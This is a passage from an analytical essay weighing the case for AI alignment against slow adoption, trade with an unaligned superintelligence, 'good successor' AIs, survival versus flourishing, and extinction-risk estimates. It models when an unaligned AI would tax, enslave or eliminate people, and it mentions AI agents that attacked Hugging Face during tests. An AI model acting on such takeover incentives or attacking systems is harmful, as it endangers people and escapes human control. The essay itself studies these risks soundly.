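Slow adoption would protect people from handing over control too quickly, but it wouldn't protect them from an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their defence against misuse is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. In the early years of the internet, malicious programs spread by themselves from computer to computer, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops. People responded by patching software faster, automating their testing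 and paying strangers to report flaws, rather than by restricting computers. Tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and they became important to defenders, who have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The same approach could work against biological weapons, because screening orders for synthetic DNA helps whether or not an attacker has used AI.

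Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect this to happen smoothly or by itself. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and the two writers call the American government's efforts so far underwhelming.

The events of 2026 support their view of the economy better than their view of control. In their later essay, they note that growth in the United States has been average, unemployment has stayed below 5 per cent, and jobs and wages have risen even in occupations that seemed easy to automate. But Claude Mythos 5 and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage during tests, without any firm having to adopt them first. Slow adoption does not prevent such damage if a developer leaves an internet connection open by mistake.

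Neither attack came anywhere near a takeover. This is consistent with society being resilient, but also with these systems being too weak to do worse.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their argument mostly postpones the dependence on alignment. They reject scenarios of sudden AI takeoff and decline to picture a world beyond the one they describe. Their own *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls their subject the medium-term future. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress towards something very much like AGI over the next few decades. If that happens, organisations will eventually rely on such systems for important work, and people's safety may depend on how the systems choose to act. Until then, a less reliable system is tolerable because people can recover from its failures.

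### Would they leave people alone?

An AI system with a decisive strategic advantage might still do better by trading with people than by destroying them. The economist Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, tests this with a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc that people own. Thompson then removes people's defences one by one.

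| People's position | What the AI does | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Buys the zinc | Punishing the theft costs people less than tolerating it |
| They can't punish theft, but can move to a rival AI's territory | Takes some of the zinc each year | The AI is patient enough |
| They can neither punish theft nor leave | Taxes them | The AI is patient enough |
| The AI has only one chance to take anything | Pays for zinc in advance | The AI is patient enough; otherwise it ignores them |

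Suppose people can't punish the AI or get away from it. If it takes everything, it gets 100 units this year but only 10 in each later year, because people no longer have much reason to produce. If it taxes them, it gets 30 every year. An AI that values each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's would value taking everything at 190 and taxing at 300, so it would tax. One that values each year at only half of the previous year would value them at 110 and 60, so it would take everything. In general, the AI taxes if

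*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

where *S* is what it gets by taking everything, *s* is what it gets in each later year, *T* is the yearly tax and *δ* is the value of next year's income relative to this year's. In the example, *δ* has to be at least 78 per cent. The same formula covers people who can move to a rival, except that income falls because they leave, not because they stop producing.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since a system with backups has no natural lifespan. Some researchers want to make AI care only about the short term so that it won't seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because such a system would have less reason to hold back if it became very powerful anyway.

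An AI with only one chance to take anything has no future income to protect. People can still make theft pointless by producing only enough zinc for themselves and making more only after the AI pays for it. Suppose buying zinc is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 8. It will pay in advance if zinc delivered later is worth at least 80 per cent as much to it as zinc delivered now.

Apart from the threat of punishment, these protections all depend on the AI wanting something that people produce. Thompson argues that it would, even if it were better than people at everything. Its computing power might be worth more in engineering than in mining, so it could leave the mining to them. This principle, comparative advantage, shows that both sides can gain from trade, but not that the stronger side gains by keeping the weaker one alive. If a miner produces zinc worth 6, but solar panels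 on the land that feeds him would produce power worth 10, the AI loses 4 by letting him stay.

Patience then makes things worse for people. In the tax example, suppose machines could produce 40 units a year once people were gone. At *δ* = 90 per cent, getting rid of people is worth 460 to the AI, while taxing them is still worth 300. This gap widens as the AI becomes more patient.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to rob them, but it might poison their air or take over their farmland as a side effect. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, but it's hard to see what they could offer it.

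Even where the protections hold, most of them don't lead to a good future. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people, and says it would give them food, medical care and education to the extent that this increased their output. People who had to pay tax to a machine forever would have permanently lost control of their future, which is an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. People clearly stay in charge only in the case where they can punish theft. In that case the AI obeys the law because that is the cheapest way to get zinc, so society could tolerate some misaligned systems as long as it remained strong enough to punish them. The other arrangements might postpone extinction until people consume more than they produce, but they don't make alignment unnecessary.

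### Would a world run by unaligned AI be worth anything?

An unaligned AI that took over might still do something valuable with the rest of the universe. In 2018, Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would be "good successors", meaning that it would be reasonable to hand them control. An AI would qualify only if he would rather hand it control than take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth 1, the successor's future must be worth more than 0.9.

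Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors, mainly because of the golden rule. He would hesitate to harm a civilisation on another star for much the same reasons he would hesitate to harm another country. He imagines people building AI by simulating evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than their own, then giving that civilisation control of the real world. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its home and gain another, which seems better than each accepting a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations could take a new world without giving up their old one, so the simulators would have to check that their successors would also have handed over their own world. Christiano admits that the plan is crazy and impractical. At most, it shows that good successors are possible, and nobody trains AI this way.

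People who are optimistic about unaligned AI often think of it as humanity's child. Christiano finds it equally accurate to compare AI with a corporation, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit. He also warns against confusing an AI that deserves kindness with one that would do good things with the galaxies. A conscious system could deserve kindness without using the galaxies well, and developers could train a system to seem sympathetic even if neither were true of it. An unaligned future could even be worse than an empty one. Animals probably evolved pain because it guides their behaviour, and an AI that didn't care about suffering might build workers that feel pain if that were efficient.

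*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* presents a less pessimistic view. A total utilitarian cares about the wellbeing of all conscious beings, human or not, and it isn't obvious that unaligned AIs would be less conscious than aligned ones or create fewer conscious beings. The essay concludes that, for a total utilitarian, alignment work might make no difference on balance. It argues that the work has a much clearer benefit for anyone who particularly wants to preserve humanity or help people alive today. A commenter replies that humans who reflected heavily on what to do would probably become more altruistic, but grants that no individual consideration makes a strong case against unaligned AI.

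Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI's own flourishing would recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align it. He thought further reflection could lower this estimate to zero or raise it above 90 per cent. If a quarter is right, failure loses three-quarters as much value as it would if the AI's flourishing counted for nothing, which slightly lowers how reliable alignment work has to be.

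People could do without alignment only if they knew which unaligned AIs would be good successors and built one of those. But an AI that people chose because they approved of what it would do is already close to being aligned. Christiano considers building an unaligned successor only a fallback. With an aligned AI, people could think for longer and still hand over control later, but they couldn't count on an unaligned AI to give control back.

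### What if nobody builds superintelligence?

Some critics think that superintelligence can't exist, or at least not in the form people usually imagine. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and Thorstad cites two works, one his own, for doubts that anyone could build by 2070 machines powerful enough to disempower humanity. A permanent limit on what AI can do would remove the danger from misaligned superintelligence without anyone having to solve alignment, but an obstacle limited to present methods would only postpone the danger until somebody found a better method.

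The limit would also have to be fairly low, because a million copies of a system no smarter than a person could still cooperate, and AI that only matched human workers and soldiers could still cause gradual disempowerment.

People could also choose not to build superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, doubt that governments could restrict AI as they have restricted nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Governments would have to keep extending their control over research and publishing, and a single discovery that made training much cheaper could make those controls ineffective.

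This is a good argument against relying on restrictions to stop existing capabilities from spreading. A ban on building superintelligence would be easier in one respect, because there would be no existing system for others to catch up with. But the ban would have to last, and with a 1 per cent chance of being broken each year, it would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century. An indefinite ban would probably need a permanent global institution to enforce it, and that institution could also lock in other things.

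Whether a future without superintelligence could be good depends partly on how much one hopes for. Common-sense utopia doesn't obviously require superintelligence, although people would have to deal with pandemics and nuclear weapons without it. If they would be content with that, never building superintelligence could remove the need to align it. Someone who thinks a good future means filling billions of galaxies with flourishing minds is more likely to see a permanent ban on building it as a disaster, and Bostrom counts never reaching advanced technology as an existential catastrophe. People who want this larger future would still need to align superintelligence eventually, so a ban would mainly give them time to learn how.

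## How much is success worth compared with other improvements?

Even if aligned AI is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a good future, working on it could still do more good than anything else. We usually judge this by comparing its expected value with that of other ways to improve the future. To calculate an action's expected value, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. For example, a rescue with a 50 per cent chance of saving ten people and a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody has an expected value of five lives. The calculation is unreliable if the probabilities are.

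### Survival and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, models the expected value of the long-term future as the product of two factors, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that nothing this century locks in a future of almost no value. Extinction would lock in such a future, and so would a takeover by AI that creates nothing worthwhile. Flourishing is how good the future will be on average if we survive in this sense, as a percentage of the best feasible future.

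MacAskill uses illustrative figures that he says are close to his own views. He assumes an 80 per cent chance of surviving and, if we survive, a future worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one. The expected value is then 8 per cent. Removing all the risk would raise it to 10 per cent. So would raising the value of a surviving future from 10 to 12.5 per cent, since 80 per cent of 12.5 is 10. Making every surviving future as good as feasible would raise the expected value to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 percentage points, compared with 2 from removing the risk.

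These results depend heavily on the two starting figures. The first three rows of the table use figures from MacAskill's essay and its supplement, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), and the last two use invented figures. The gains are in percentage points of the value of the best feasible future.

| Chance of surviving | Value of the future if we survive | Gain from removing all the risk | Gain from making surviving futures as good as feasible |
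|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 | 8 |
| 5% | 10% | 9.5 | 4.5 |

Flourishing has more room for improvement whenever the first percentage is higher than the second. The fourth row describes someone who expects people to use their power well as long as they keep it. The fifth is closer to Yudkowsky's view. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill accepts that his argument doesn't work for people who think doom is very likely, but points out that most estimates are much lower. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction this century at about 1 per cent, and the forecasting site Metaculus puts it at about 4 per cent. Ord's figure for all existential risk is one in six.

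The model also treats the two factors as independent, which they may not be. Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and would otherwise achieve 19 per cent of the possible value. A badly run one has a 38 per cent risk and would otherwise achieve 1 per cent. The average risk is still 20 per cent and the average value is still 10 per cent. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that they saved a badly run world, so the future they saved achieves on average only 1.9 per cent of the possible value, about a fifth of the 10 per cent that the model assumes.

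This argument is probably weaker for alignment than for, say, nuclear war, because alignment could be hard for technical reasons unrelated to how well people run the world. Forethought gives an example that points the other way. If a given amount of computation can achieve far more than people realise, an AI takeover is more likely and would ruin a more valuable future.

### Two kinds of impact

Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb, tells people to concentrate on survival. The name comes from maximising the probability of an "OK outcome". MacAskill and Assadi reject the rule in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*. They compare each action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which people simply waste the time or money, and split the difference in expected value into two parts:

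(*Px* − *Pb*)*Kb* + *Px*(*Kx* − *Kb*)

- *Px* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if people take the action.
- *Pb* is the same probability under the baseline.
- *Kx* is the expected value of the future if people take the action and no existential catastrophe occurs.
- *Kb* is the same value under the baseline.

An action's impact has two parts. Existential impact comes from making catastrophe less likely, and trajectory impact comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe. Under maxipok, only existential impact counts.

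MacAskill and Assadi use a hypothetical case about bioweapons to show how this can go wrong. In it, small terrorist groups have become able to kill everyone on Earth, and there is a 1 per cent chance that one of them will do so this century. A strong world government would eliminate this risk. It would also make the world less diverse and lock in more authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at all later times.

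*Pb* is 0.99 and *Px* is 1. If we set *Kb* at 1, *Kx* is 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. The world government therefore makes the future about 4 per cent worse, but someone following Maxipok would choose it.

If the risk were above 5 per cent, the government would be the better choice. The example therefore shows that Maxipok can give bad advice, but not that it often does so. Maxipok's defenders can appeal to Dichotomy, according to which no action has much trajectory impact. They can also argue that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects, because the effects of everything else fade over millions of years.

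That second defence creates a problem for people who work on alignment. MacAskill and Assadi point out that if even worldwide dictatorships don't last, the only thing left to prevent is the end of the civilisation that humans started. AI systems that took over would continue that civilisation, even if they killed every human. Supporters of alignment therefore have to argue that a takeover would have permanent effects without ending civilisation, and it would be surprising if nothing else could do the same.

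MacAskill and Assadi would replace Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. Alignment would easily qualify on MacAskill's figures, since cutting the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. But decisions about the rights of digital minds or how to divide up outer space might also qualify.

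### Where alignment fits

Alignment work can increase *P* by stopping AI from taking over. It can also increase *K* if the systems people keep control of give honest advice, refuse to help with coups, or care about the beings their work affects. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) makes human flourishing the aim of alignment. The team includes people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

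Suppose, starting from MacAskill's figures, that a research programme raises the chance of surviving from 80 to 84 per cent. Its existential impact is 0.4 percentage points. If it also raises the value of surviving futures from 10 to 10.5 per cent, its trajectory impact is another 0.42 points, which roughly doubles the benefit. But if the programme mainly makes AI obey whoever owns it, and the value of surviving futures falls to 9.5 per cent, the loss slightly outweighs the gain in safety. On these figures, what people do with aligned AI matters too much for safety researchers to ignore.

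Whether preventing a takeover counts as work on survival depends on how bad the takeover would be. Forethought counts a future as survival unless its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. If, as Christiano guesses, a takeover would lose only about three-quarters of the value at stake, many takeovers count as survival, and preventing them is work on flourishing. The label doesn't affect how much good the work does, but it means someone could agree with MacAskill that flourishing has more room for improvement and still think alignment is the best thing to work on.

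### Why high risk lowers the stakes

The two-factor model leaves out the danger of catastrophe in later centuries, because Forethought assumes that nobody can change it today. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, included this danger by extending a model that Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed. He concluded that people who think the risk is high generally have less reason to reduce it. His later paper *High risk, low reward* gives the full argument.

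Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and each brings the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − *r*, two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The value of the future is therefore

*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 20 per cent, the future is worth 4*v*. If people remove all of this century's risk, they are certain to get through the century, which is worth *v*. They then face the same 20 per cent risk as before, so what follows is still worth 4*v*. The total is 5*v*, so removing the risk adds only *v*, the value of one century.

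Removing this century's risk adds *v* to the value of the future, however large the risk is. If *r* is 1 per cent, for example, the value rises from 99*v* to 100*v*. Removing 20 points of risk gains no more than removing one, so each point is worth a twentieth as much to a pessimist who puts the risk at 20 per cent as to an optimist who puts it at 1 per cent.

A century of human life is still extremely valuable, but people who put existential risk above everything else usually assume a much longer future. Bostrom used his estimate of 10^16 future lives to argue that cutting existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replies that most of those lives depend on humanity surviving for millions of centuries. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million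 chance of lasting ten million centuries, the risk would have to average less than about two in a million per century, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than 20 per cent. So a seemingly tiny cut in total risk requires an enormous cut in the risk per century, mostly in centuries that nobody alive can influence.

Reducing risk is worth more if civilisation is growing, because there is more to lose. If the value of each century rises in a straight line (*v*, 2*v*, 3*v* and so on), removing this century's 20 per cent risk is worth 5*v*. If it rises with the square of the number of centuries, the gain is 45*v*. If it rises with the cube, as it might if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed, the gain is 605*v*. Thorstad warns that population forecasts point to decline instead, and that late growth would be worth much less because humanity might not last long enough to see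 it. Growth also makes the risk estimate more important. In the squared case, the gain is about 500,000*v* if the risk is 0.2 per cent per century instead of 20 per cent.

The best reply is that the risk won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation acquires the power to destroy itself and either learns to limit that power or perishes. If the risk is 20 per cent this century but only 0.01 per cent in each later one, the future is worth 8,000*v*. Removing this century's risk raises that to 10,000*v*, so the gain is 2,000 centuries instead of one.

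This reply works only if the dangerous period is short and what follows is very safe. The table gives the value, under Thorstad's formula, of removing all of this century's risk when the risk is 20 per cent per century until that period ends.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 4*v* | 1*v* |
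| 0.1% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 28*v* | 1*v* |
| 0.01% | 2,000*v* | 1,600*v* | 269*v* | 1*v* |

Thorstad compares this with someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend, but who will have a long and happy life if they survive it. They should do almost anything to survive until Monday. If the same danger lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might do better to enjoy the time they had.

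Thorstad's argument doesn't change how survival compares with flourishing. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, making every century 25 per cent better raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 5*v*. If the perils end after this century, the same improvement raises it from 8,000*v* to 10,000*v*. In both cases, removing this century's risk would add exactly as much. The 25 per cent improvement is equivalent to MacAskill's step from 10 to 12.5 per cent. High risk in later centuries makes both kinds of long-term work less valuable compared with helping people alive today. Survival does have the advantage that getting through this century can't be undone, while an improvement in quality is worth this much only if it lasts as long as civilisation does.

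### Would aligned AI end the time of perils?

Thorstad considers three ways the perils might end without help from AI, and finds none of them convincing. Humanity might become wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope, but neither explains why it would become so much wiser so soon. Even if the world united, a country with a twentieth of its population would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as it has now. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as they do on clean air. But most pessimists think the danger comes from new technology, and safety research can be dangerous too, since a system that can push asteroids away from the Earth can also push them towards it. Settling other planets would help against supervolcanoes and asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 per century, and a few colonists on Mars are unlikely to stop a superintelligence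 that has conquered the Earth.

Thorstad doesn't assess the possibility that AI could end the perils, because it raises too many questions for one paper. But if AI couldn't end them, the case for alignment would be much weaker. Suppose misaligned AI accounts for half of a 20 per cent risk in every century, and other dangers for the rest. A complete and permanent solution to alignment would then halve the risk and raise the value of the future from 4*v* to 9*v*. That gain is well worth having, but it's far below 2,000*v*. To be worth thousands of centuries, aligned AI would also have to protect people from engineered diseases, nuclear war and any other dangers that arise.

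Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, examines this idea for the research group Rethink Priorities. He breaks the case into 18 premises, including several about ethics and the value of future lives. Five concern what happens once somebody has built aligned AI:

- It is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks.
- It can also stop misaligned AI that somebody builds later.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
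- Nobody with bad aims ever gains control of it.
- No unforeseen danger destroys humanity first.

Supporters think these premises are quite plausible. Bernard quotes one who expects aligned AI to block misaligned AI "and many other things", and who thinks civilisation has a better than even chance of reaching a state where the risk is close to zero. Another expects the future to be short and grim without AI, probably because people will kill themselves with synthetic biology.

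The premise about other risks is the one I would expect critics to press hardest, and engineered diseases show why.

Either defence has to be easier than attack once both sides have advanced AI, or AI has to stop people from making the weapons. Nobody knows yet whether the technology will favour attack or defence, and stopping people from making weapons might take more surveillance than they would accept. War between great powers could be even harder to prevent, and AI might make it more likely by speeding up arms races. Developers might also have to make AI less capable to keep it safe, which would leave it less able to deal with other problems.

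Bernard thinks a low probability for the whole case is reasonable. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 75 per cent chance of being true, the chance that they were all true would be 0.56 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be about 1 in 260,000. He warns that these figures mean little, because the case may not need every premise and some premises make others more likely. For instance, an AI able to prevent pandemics is more likely to be able to stop a misaligned rival too. If the five premises about aligned AI each had a 75 per cent chance of being true, the chance that they were all true would be about 24 per cent, even if they were independent.

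Supporters don't need to be confident that the perils will end. Even a 1 per cent chance that they end after this century, with the risk then falling to 0.01 per cent, would make removing this century's risk worth about 21*v* on average, compared with *v* if there were no such chance. Nearly all of that value would come from a very unlikely outcome, and many people are uncomfortable basing a decision on that.

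Safety might also make the future worse in other ways. An AI that kept the peace by watching everyone would resemble the world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example. That government did more harm than good because it removed a 1 per cent risk in only one century but made the whole future 5 per cent less valuable. The case for permanent control is stronger if the risk recurs. If the same risk returned every century and the government removed it each time, the government would do more good than harm in any future of ten centuries or more.

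### Neglectedness and tractability

What people should work on depends on how much there is to gain, which Forethought calls a problem's scale, but also on how little others are doing about the problem (its neglectedness) and how much progress extra effort would bring (its tractability).

Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival. Most people badly want to stay alive, even if they don't yet do much about existential risk. The American government values preventing one death at around $10 million. By that measure, cutting the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the United States by 0.1 percentage points would be worth more than $1 trillion to Americans. As the dangers become more obvious, some of this concern should turn into money and political pressure. Hardly anyone has a similar personal stake in how people use distant galaxies. But popular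 causes can still contain neglected problems. For example, many people worry about autocracy, but very few work on preventing coups that use AI.

The same facts also suggest that flourishing is harder to work on. It's easier to alert people to a danger they already fear than to make them care about something new, and some people would resist the changes. For example, those who profit from AI labour might oppose rights for AI systems even if the systems deserved them. A single company can fund alignment research, and a single country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but many governments would probably need to agree on rules for settling space or treating digital minds.

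Timing is another difficulty. Some of these questions will arise only after AI has become very capable, when AI systems could do much of the work and today's efforts might be irrelevant. One reply in a discussion of Forethought's newsletter says the argument for leaving flourishing until later is generally overstated and works only if problems that aren't urgent stop being neglected. But new fields take years to produce results, and Forethought accepts that work in the most neglected areas looks better if AGI is at least three years away.

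Forethought has a general reason to think that flourishing isn't hopelessly intractable. Suppose that doubling the resources spent on a typical problem solves about 10 per cent of it. If a problem were ten times less tractable, each doubling would solve only 1 per cent, so solving 10 per cent would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the original resources. If it were ten times more tractable, one doubling would nearly solve it. Few problems are as extreme as either, so tractability usually varies by no more than a factor of about 100.

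With MacAskill's figures, ensuring flourishing would gain 36 times as much value as ensuring survival. If flourishing is also ten times more neglected but 100 times less tractable, an extra dollar does 3.6 times as much good when spent on flourishing (36 × 10 ÷ 100). But if people have a 65 per cent chance of surviving and can expect half the possible value if they do, flourishing has only 1.9 times the scale, and the extra dollar instead does about five times as much good when spent on survival. MacAskill claims only that the two are roughly comparable, and he considers tractability the weakest part of his case.

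He also notes that AI safety looked highly intractable a decade ago and became tractable because people worked on it. That's a good reason to find out whether the same is true of space governance or the rights of digital minds. But alignment researchers now have problems they can measure and methods that partly work, and nobody has shown that work would produce the same in fields where success depends on changing what people want.

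## What if the probabilities cannot be trusted?

MacAskill's comparison of survival with flourishing starts from an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century. Someone who starts from 5 per cent gets the opposite answer, and nobody can prove either figure wrong. People deciding what to do about AI therefore need a way to choose when they don't trust the probabilities, and philosophers disagree about what that way should be.

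### Risk and deep uncertainty

An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing a red ball is one in three, but the chance of drawing a black one could be anything from zero to two in three. Economists since Frank Knight have called the first case risk and the second uncertainty. Uncertainty is deep when the evidence doesn't justify any precise probability.

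Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability explains both choices, because the first makes sense only if black is less likely than red, and the second only if black is more likely. Mogensen (2019) discusses this example, which comes from Daniel Ellsberg, in *Maximal cluelessness*. He suggests that when the evidence is this poor, a set of probabilities may represent a reasonable person's beliefs better than a single one does.

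The probability of an AI catastrophe is especially hard to estimate. Car insurers can estimate risk from records of millions of accidents, but no AI has ever taken over the world, so there is no past frequency to start from. People also disagree about whether training an AI is more like evolution or like raising a child, so they draw very different probabilities from the same evidence.

Forecasters' past successes give little reason to trust these probabilities either. *Axiological Cluelessness*, a preprint (Kruus, 2025), cites Philip Tetlock's twenty-year study of political and economic experts, whose accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range questions, do better, but nobody has measured their accuracy over long periods. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress on three standard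 tests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That doesn't show that they also underestimated the danger, since faster progress could speed up safety research too.

### How far apart the estimates are

The most ambitious attempt to get agreement was the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022 with superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that discussion and cash prizes were meant to bring the two groups to similar answers, but they didn't. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 from any cause a 6 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the experts'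 figure was 3 per cent, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, as Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports from The Economist.

Individual estimates vary even more, partly because people are estimating different things. At an online symposium in March 2025 (Tremlett, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, 2025), a participant called finm asked how likely it was that intelligent life from Earth would go extinct this century. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave a figure for human extinction (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, endorsed a similar figure on the BBC that month (IBTimes Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts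 Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

| Who | When | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | The same | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers in AI Impacts' survey | December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 10% (median) |
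| finm | March 2025 | Intelligent life from Earth goes extinct this century, with surviving AI counted as intelligent life | Much less than 1% |
| MacAskill | March 2025 | Intelligent life from Earth passes the point of no return towards extinction this century, from any cause | 1–5% |
| Greg Colbourn, campaigner for a global pause | March 2025 | Misaligned superintelligence wipes out the biosphere this century, unless a moratorium stops it | About 90% |
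| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | More than 10% |
| Hinton | September 2026 | The same | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |

If AI killed everyone and carried on by itself, finm would not count that as extinction, but Colbourn would, because he doubts that such an AI would matter morally. Some of the gap between their figures therefore comes from how they define extinction, and the rest comes from disagreement about what will happen.

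Estimates also change as people repeat them. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) first gives Hubinger's timeframe as "within the next decade" and a few lines later as "by 2030". If the risk were constant, a 10 per cent chance over ten years would be only about 4 per cent by 2030. Shendruk mainly objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. Hinton would probably agree, since he said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

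Leaving out the number doesn't solve the problem, however. Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). "Meaningful" could mean 2 per cent or 40, and a government would respond differently to each. Averaging people's answers doesn't settle much either, because the result depends on which average is used. If one forecaster says 1 per cent and another says 90, their ordinary average is about 46 per cent, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 9.

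Forecasters agree much more about lesser disasters. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters between 19 May and 10 June 2026 how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 per cent and the median superforecaster 70 per cent. So the low probabilities of extinction that superforecasters gave in 2022 needn't come from a general belief that AI is harmless. The dispute seems to be mostly about how an ordinary disaster would become a permanent one, and there are no past cases of that to learn from.

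### When side effects could outweigh the purpose

Even people who agree on how likely a catastrophe is may not know whether their efforts make it less likely. Someone who stops to help an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds. This changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, and one of those children might grow up to be a dictator. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves calls this kind of ignorance "simple" and considers it harmless. For every story in which helping leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does, so the two cancel out when we calculate expected value.

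Greaves is more worried about what she calls complex cluelessness. In these cases people have specific reasons to expect good side effects and other specific reasons to expect bad ones, and no obvious way to weigh them. Bed nets that protect children from malaria are her main example. Saving children adds to the population at first, but parents may have fewer children when more of them survive. A larger population might strain the environment, or it might produce more inventions. These arguments aren't mirror images of each other, so there's no reason to assume that they cancel out. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves thinks.)

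Mogensen uses this to challenge ordinary charity rankings. The Against Malaria Foundation can save a young child's life for a few thousand dollars by providing bed nets, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant the wish of a critically ill child. The nets look obviously better, but if the long-term future is as valuable as Bostrom thinks, even a minute effect on the chance of extinction matters more than the lives saved directly, and nobody knows whether the nets make extinction more or less likely. Under some reasonable probabilities, granting wishes might therefore do more expected good.

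Mogensen thinks people in this position could reasonably follow the *maximality rule*. Under this rule, they should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability they consider reasonable. Otherwise they may choose either. Someone who wanted only to do the most good would then have no obligation to choose the nets.

Mogensen doubts that the maximality rule would require even work on AI risk, because there is no good evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aim and little prospect of getting any. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent, and that a research programme would directly reduce it to 9 per cent. The programme would also make AI more useful to companies, which might speed up their race, and it might teach people something about dangerous systems that a careless developer could use. If these side effects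 could add between zero and two percentage points, the risk would end up between 9 and 11 per cent. Under the maximality rule, funding the programme is then neither better nor worse than doing nothing. The same problem would arise if everyone agreed on 5 or 50 per cent, because the uncertainty is about what the programme changes.

One reply is that people should settle on a best guess, and Greaves allows that this may be right in the end. Someone who guesses that the side effects add about half a point would conclude that the programme is worth funding. But someone else with the same evidence might guess one and a half points and oppose it, and neither could show that the other had made a mistake.

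I think a better reply is that people can look for work with fewer side effects. If a test for deception would reduce the risk by one percentage point, and its side effects couldn't add more than half a point, then on every estimate it would be better than doing nothing. The test could still have effects nobody has thought of, but these look more like Greaves's simple kind unless there is some specific reason to expect them to be bad.

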